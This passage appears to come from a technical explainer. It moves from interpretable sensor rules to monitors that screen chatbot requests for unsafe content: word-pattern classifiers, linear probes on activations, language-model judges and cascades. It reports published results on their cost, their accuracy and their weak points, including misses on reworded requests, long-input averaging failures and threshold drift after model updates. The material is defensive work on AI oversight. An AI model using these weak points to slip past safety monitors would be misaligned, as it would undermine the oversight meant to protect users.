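A readable model can also respond to the order of events. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about when measurements cross their limits. The fan's original rule would miss a bearing that rattles faintly and then heats up, but this rule detects it:

eventually[0, 10 s] (vibration > 4 and eventually[0, 30 s] (temperature > 60))

It raises an alarm if the vibration exceeds 4 millimeters per second at some point in the first 10 seconds of a window and the temperature exceeds 60 °C within the following 30 seconds. Suppose the sensor records these values:

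| Time (seconds) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration (mm/s) | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 48 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 63 |

The rattle exceeds its limit by 1.2 at 10 seconds. Thirty seconds later, the temperature exceeds its limit by 3 degrees, barely soon enough after the rattle to set off the alarm. If the temperature had peaked at 60, or if the rattle had come at 0 seconds, the rule would not have fired. An engineer can therefore trace the alarm to two readings and the time between them. The program only has to store the time of the last rattle and make a few comparisons per reading.

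In *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, Ferfoglia describes STELLE, a system that measures how well a series matches each formula in a set of temporal-logic formulas and learns how much weight to give each one. Its explanations come from the same calculation as its predictions. An engineer can read each formula, but a decision that combines many of them is harder to check than a single rule.

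Shapelets are short characteristic patterns that a classifier searches for in a longer series. Suppose the shapelet for a rattle is 2, 5, 2 and the sensor reports 2.1, 2.0, 4.8, 2.2 and 2.0. The classifier slides the shapelet along the series and adds up the squared differences at each position. The best match starts at the second reading, where the sum is 0² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the limit is 0.5, the classifier reports a rattle, and an engineer can see where the match occurred and how close it was.

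Shapelets can also help explain a neural network. *CoLaX* (2026) describes ShapeX, which uses them to divide a series into meaningful segments and then computes a Shapley value for each one. Eight segments give only 256 subsets to test, but the explanation is still post-hoc and doesn't make the network itself easier to interpret.

Even a network designed to be interpretable may need such tests. *AnchorMoE* (2026) presents such a classifier and checks its explanations on artificial series with planted patterns of 16 readings. The temporal-logic rule above doesn't need this check, because its explanation is the whole calculation.

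Ferfoglia reports that STELLE's accuracy is competitive on standard benchmarks with one or several measurements, but notes trade-offs between accuracy, readability and the range of patterns the formulas can express. These benchmarks do not test a live alarm with a deadline. The contest for tiny defibrillator detectors came closer to such a test, and there the readable peak-counting rule was somewhat less accurate than the winning CNN.

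## Monitors for unsafe requests to language models

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor conversations for requests that the model should not answer, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A monitor can check the request before the model replies, or check the reply as the model writes it. The user waits during either check. Checking the request delays the first word of the reply, while a monitor that checks the reply has to stop the text before the harmful part reaches the screen. The stream of measurements here is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

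### From word counts to a second language model

The monitors that need the least computation look for word patterns. A common method, TF-IDF, gives each word or short phrase a value that rises with its frequency in the request and falls with its frequency in all requests. A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A reviewer can list the words that contributed most to the sum. If the monitor blocks "How do I kill a process on my server?", "kill" will probably be near the top of the list, and the reviewer can see what caused the false alarm.

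A linear probe computes a similar sum from different inputs. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. The probe's score is

σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

where the h's are activations, the w's and b are learned, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a tiny probe uses three activations of 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 2, and b is −2. The sum is 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 − 2 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69. If the limit is 0.9, there is no alarm.

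A reviewer can check this arithmetic and see that the third activation added 1.0 to the sum, but can't see what any of the activations stand for. Real probes also have far more inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of a probe that uses every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and adds up about 188,000 activations for each token.

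The probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. It needs so few because the chatbot has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

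The option that takes the most compute is a second language model that processes the whole text and returns a verdict. A reviewer can compare the verdict with the text and prompt the model for an explanation. But that explanation is post hoc and may not match the calculation that produced the verdict.

### Familiar requests on an ordinary processor

Many companies run their monitors on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary processors are enough. They combined nine public datasets into 43,523 requests, 55% of them harmful, and split these at random into training, validation and test sets. The SVM and LightGBM classified requests by word patterns and ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers also fine-tuned two Transformers, the small DeBERTa and the larger Gemma-2B, which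 ran on a GPU.

| Monitor | F1 | Average delay (ms) | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.964 | 3.4 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 49.4 | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 27.5 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 48.5 | $13.54 |

The differences in accuracy are small. LightGBM missed 131 of the 3,168 harmful test requests, and Gemma-2B missed about 92. Both raised false alarms on about 2.5% of the harmless requests.

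LightGBM was no faster than Gemma-2B, but it was cheaper because it runs on an ordinary processor, which has a lower hourly price. An SVM with both word and letter patterns took only 5.3 milliseconds, so most of LightGBM's delay probably comes from its trees, which are also too numerous to read. The SVM is the better choice for a designer who wants fast, traceable decisions, and it loses only 0.004 in F1.

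The costs are rough estimates. Majhi and colleagues measured delays on their own machines and multiplied them by the rental prices of different machines. Their formula gives $0.19 for the SVM instead of $0.17, which makes it about 70 times cheaper than Gemma-2B rather than 80. They also timed one request at a time, whereas a busy GPU can process many together at a lower cost per request.

None of these monitors could be deployed with the thresholds used in the test, because a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would block 25,000 of every million harmless requests. The F1 scores do not show how many unsafe requests each monitor would still catch at a much stricter threshold.

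### Unfamiliar requests

Majhi and colleagues also trained the monitors on four of the collections and tested them on the other five. The test set had 3,196 harmful requests but only 100 harmless ones. The false alarm figures in this table are calculated from the reported precision and sensitivity.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False alarms on 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 27% | 7 |
| LightGBM | 26% | 3 |
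| DeBERTa | 48% | about 19 |
| Gemma-2B | 66.5% | about 22 |

The word-pattern monitors missed most of the harmful requests. A word that never appeared in training has no weight, so a harmful request that uses new vocabulary gets a low score. A version that put a few hand-written patterns in front of LightGBM labelled 72% of the harmful requests "safe" with high confidence.

Gemma-2B caught about two and a half times as many harmful requests as LightGBM did, but it also flagged about seven times as many harmless ones. Some of its advantage may therefore come from flagging more requests overall.

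Majhi and colleagues warn that F1 is misleading on this test set because 97% of the requests are harmful. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0.985, higher than Gemma-2B's 0.795. They highlight Mamba-130M's score of 0.981, but this small recurrent network flagged 42 of the 100 harmless requests. They also used one trained version of Mamba for every test, and its training data probably included requests from all nine collections, so its score is not comparable with the others.

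Monitors can be compared more fairly at the same false-alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this with 15 chatbots in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. On familiar data, every monitor was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. On 2,248 reworded requests, they then set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the chatbot itself refused, typically 4.5%.

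| Monitor | Harmful reworded requests caught |
|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate language model | 39.5% |
| The chatbot's own refusals | 32% |

Monitors that used more compute caught more unsafe requests, but even the one that used the most missed six in ten. The probe caught no more than the chatbot already refused. Llama Guard 3 was also trained on different data from the probe, so its lead may not come from its size alone.

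*False Sense of Security* (2025) found an even larger drop for probes. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful.

### What a probe's score responds to

Because activations have no labels, a high score from the probe could mean that the request is harmful or that the chatbot is about to refuse it. The probe would be an independent check on the chatbot only if a high score meant that the request is harmful.

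Mishra and colleagues separated the two by looking at requests that one chatbot refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the request should not predict which chatbot refuses. Their statistic for this is 0 for a score shared by all chatbots and about 0.45 for a chatbot's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

They applied the test to Latent Guard, a detector that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The statistic was 0.04 with activations from the end of the user's request, so the detector's score had little to do with the chatbot's decision. The statistic rose to 0.23 with activations from just before the reply.

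The second position also detected more, catching 44% of the harmful reworded requests at the matched false-alarm rate. However, much of this gain came from requests that the researchers' word matching had counted as answered. In a separate check of 135 replies counted this way, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers or refusals in unusual words. The detector was therefore partly recognizing refusals that the word matching had missed.

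For a reviewer, the position the activations come from therefore matters as much as the weights. If a log stores only the final score, the reviewer cannot tell whether an alarm reflects the request or the chatbot's plan to refuse it.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

If the first stage of a cascade costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the requests, the average cost is

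c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade whose first classifier uses about a third as much compute per request as its second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little.

Replacing the first classifier with a linear probe cuts the average compute from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. The probe itself uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of traffic.

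Majhi and colleagues' cascade used LightGBM at $2.77 per million requests and passed 20.3% of the unfamiliar requests to Mamba at $6.80 per million. They give a combined cost of $3.58 per million, which leaves out LightGBM's cost for the requests it passed on. By the same formula, the full cost is 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15, which is still less than running Mamba on every request.

An efficient cascade is of little use if its first stage confidently dismisses harmful requests. On the unfamiliar requests, Majhi and colleagues' cascade passed a request to Mamba only if LightGBM scored it between 0.35 and 0.65. Most harmful requests scored lower, so adding Mamba raised sensitivity only from 28% to 40%. On familiar requests, the cascade's F1 was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM alone. Nearly all of that drop appeared when the hand-written patterns were placed in front of LightGBM, before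 Mamba was added.

Anthropic's cascades avoid part of this problem by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of harmful examples in internal tests. Most of what the first stage sends to the second is then harmless, but users don't notice unless the second stage also flags it.

### Probes and staged classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's probe keeps a running average of its token scores, much like the fan rule, so one unusual token cannot stop a reply. This requires storing only one number between tokens. When the average passes the limit, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, processes the conversation. The final decision combines both results, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

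Combining a probe with a language-model classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 test conversations, their scores agreed with each other less than the scores of two language-model classifiers did. The pair missed fewer harmful replies than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the two scores using the test data, which is a form of leakage, but equal weights did nearly as well.

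They compared four systems. Computing cost is relative to the oldest one.

| System | Computing cost | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of the last system at about 1% of the cost of running the chatbot.

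The refusal rate for the probe system comes from a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Of every million requests, the probe would pass on about 55,000 and the full system would flag about 500, or 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier version, but the table shows that the cascade without a probe refused even fewer requests. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. The trial did not establish how many of the flagged requests were harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of all traffic flagged by mistake.

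### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's experiments show a weakness of the plain linear probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. A false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than half as much as a miss, because those questions closely resemble harmful ones.

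| Monitor | Weighted error | Harmful requests missed in very long inputs | False alarms on short ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 1.05% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate language model | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

The linear probe fails on very long inputs because it averages scores over every token. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 899,980 score −1, the average is almost −1. Using the highest running average instead cut misses to 1.7% but raised false alarms on harmless long inputs from 0.5% to 13.6%.

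The selected probe solves this by computing weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so its score is not a simple weighted sum like a linear probe's. Google's better probes are therefore less simple than a linear probe, but they still cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

In Google's cascade, the probe classifies the requests it scores as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. With Flash checking about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every request costs the same, Flash would be checking only about 2% of requests, so the two figures probably describe different settings. The error bars are wide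 and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

These results informed the probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini.

### Choosing a limit for a whole conversation

A monitor that checks a reply at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple rule that accounts for this. A separate model gives the text a safety score at each step, and the alarm sounds the first time the score falls below a limit λ. To choose λ, they use conversations already labeled safe or unsafe and take the highest limit that satisfies

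(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations, R is the share of them that would set off an alarm at any step, and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 100 safe conversations and ε at 5%, the limit may produce four false alarms, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%. Five would be too many. The formula keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below ε, provided that future conversations resemble the labeled ones.

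They compared this rule, and a stricter version, with two sequential tests, which learn how scores are distributed at each step and accumulate evidence over time. The monitors had to detect harmful replies and mistakes in mathematical solutions. The simple limits were competitive overall and raised correct alarms earlier, after about half of the solution in the mathematics test. They also caught the most harmful replies in one set, nearly all of them. In the other set, a sequential test caught more, but every monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful replies.

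The alarms may be earlier partly because the monitors caught different cases. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over detected cases, so a sequential test that also catches difficult cases, but late in the text, will look slower.

The source of the score mattered more than the decision rule. Replacing the separate model with the chatbot's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

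### When the model changes under the monitor

Unlike a limit on blood pressure, a limit on a probe's score may not mean the same thing after a software update. Updating a chatbot changes its activations, so the probe's old weights produce different scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the underlying model while keeping the probes' weights and limits fixed.

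In the first nine of the 18 comparisons, most of the updates turned a raw language model into a chatbot. The probe's false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of these nine, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the other nine, which were mostly updates to existing chatbots, the rate at least doubled in two cases and fell to about a twentieth of its previous level in one. In that last case, the share of harmful requests the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

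A company that checked only the AUROC would have missed this, because the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the limit.

To repair the limit, the company keeps a set of harmless requests, scores them again after each update and moves the limit until it flags 1% of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. Shire and Kim cite a similar study in which the repair worked only when the stored requests came from the same kind of traffic as those used to validate the original limit.
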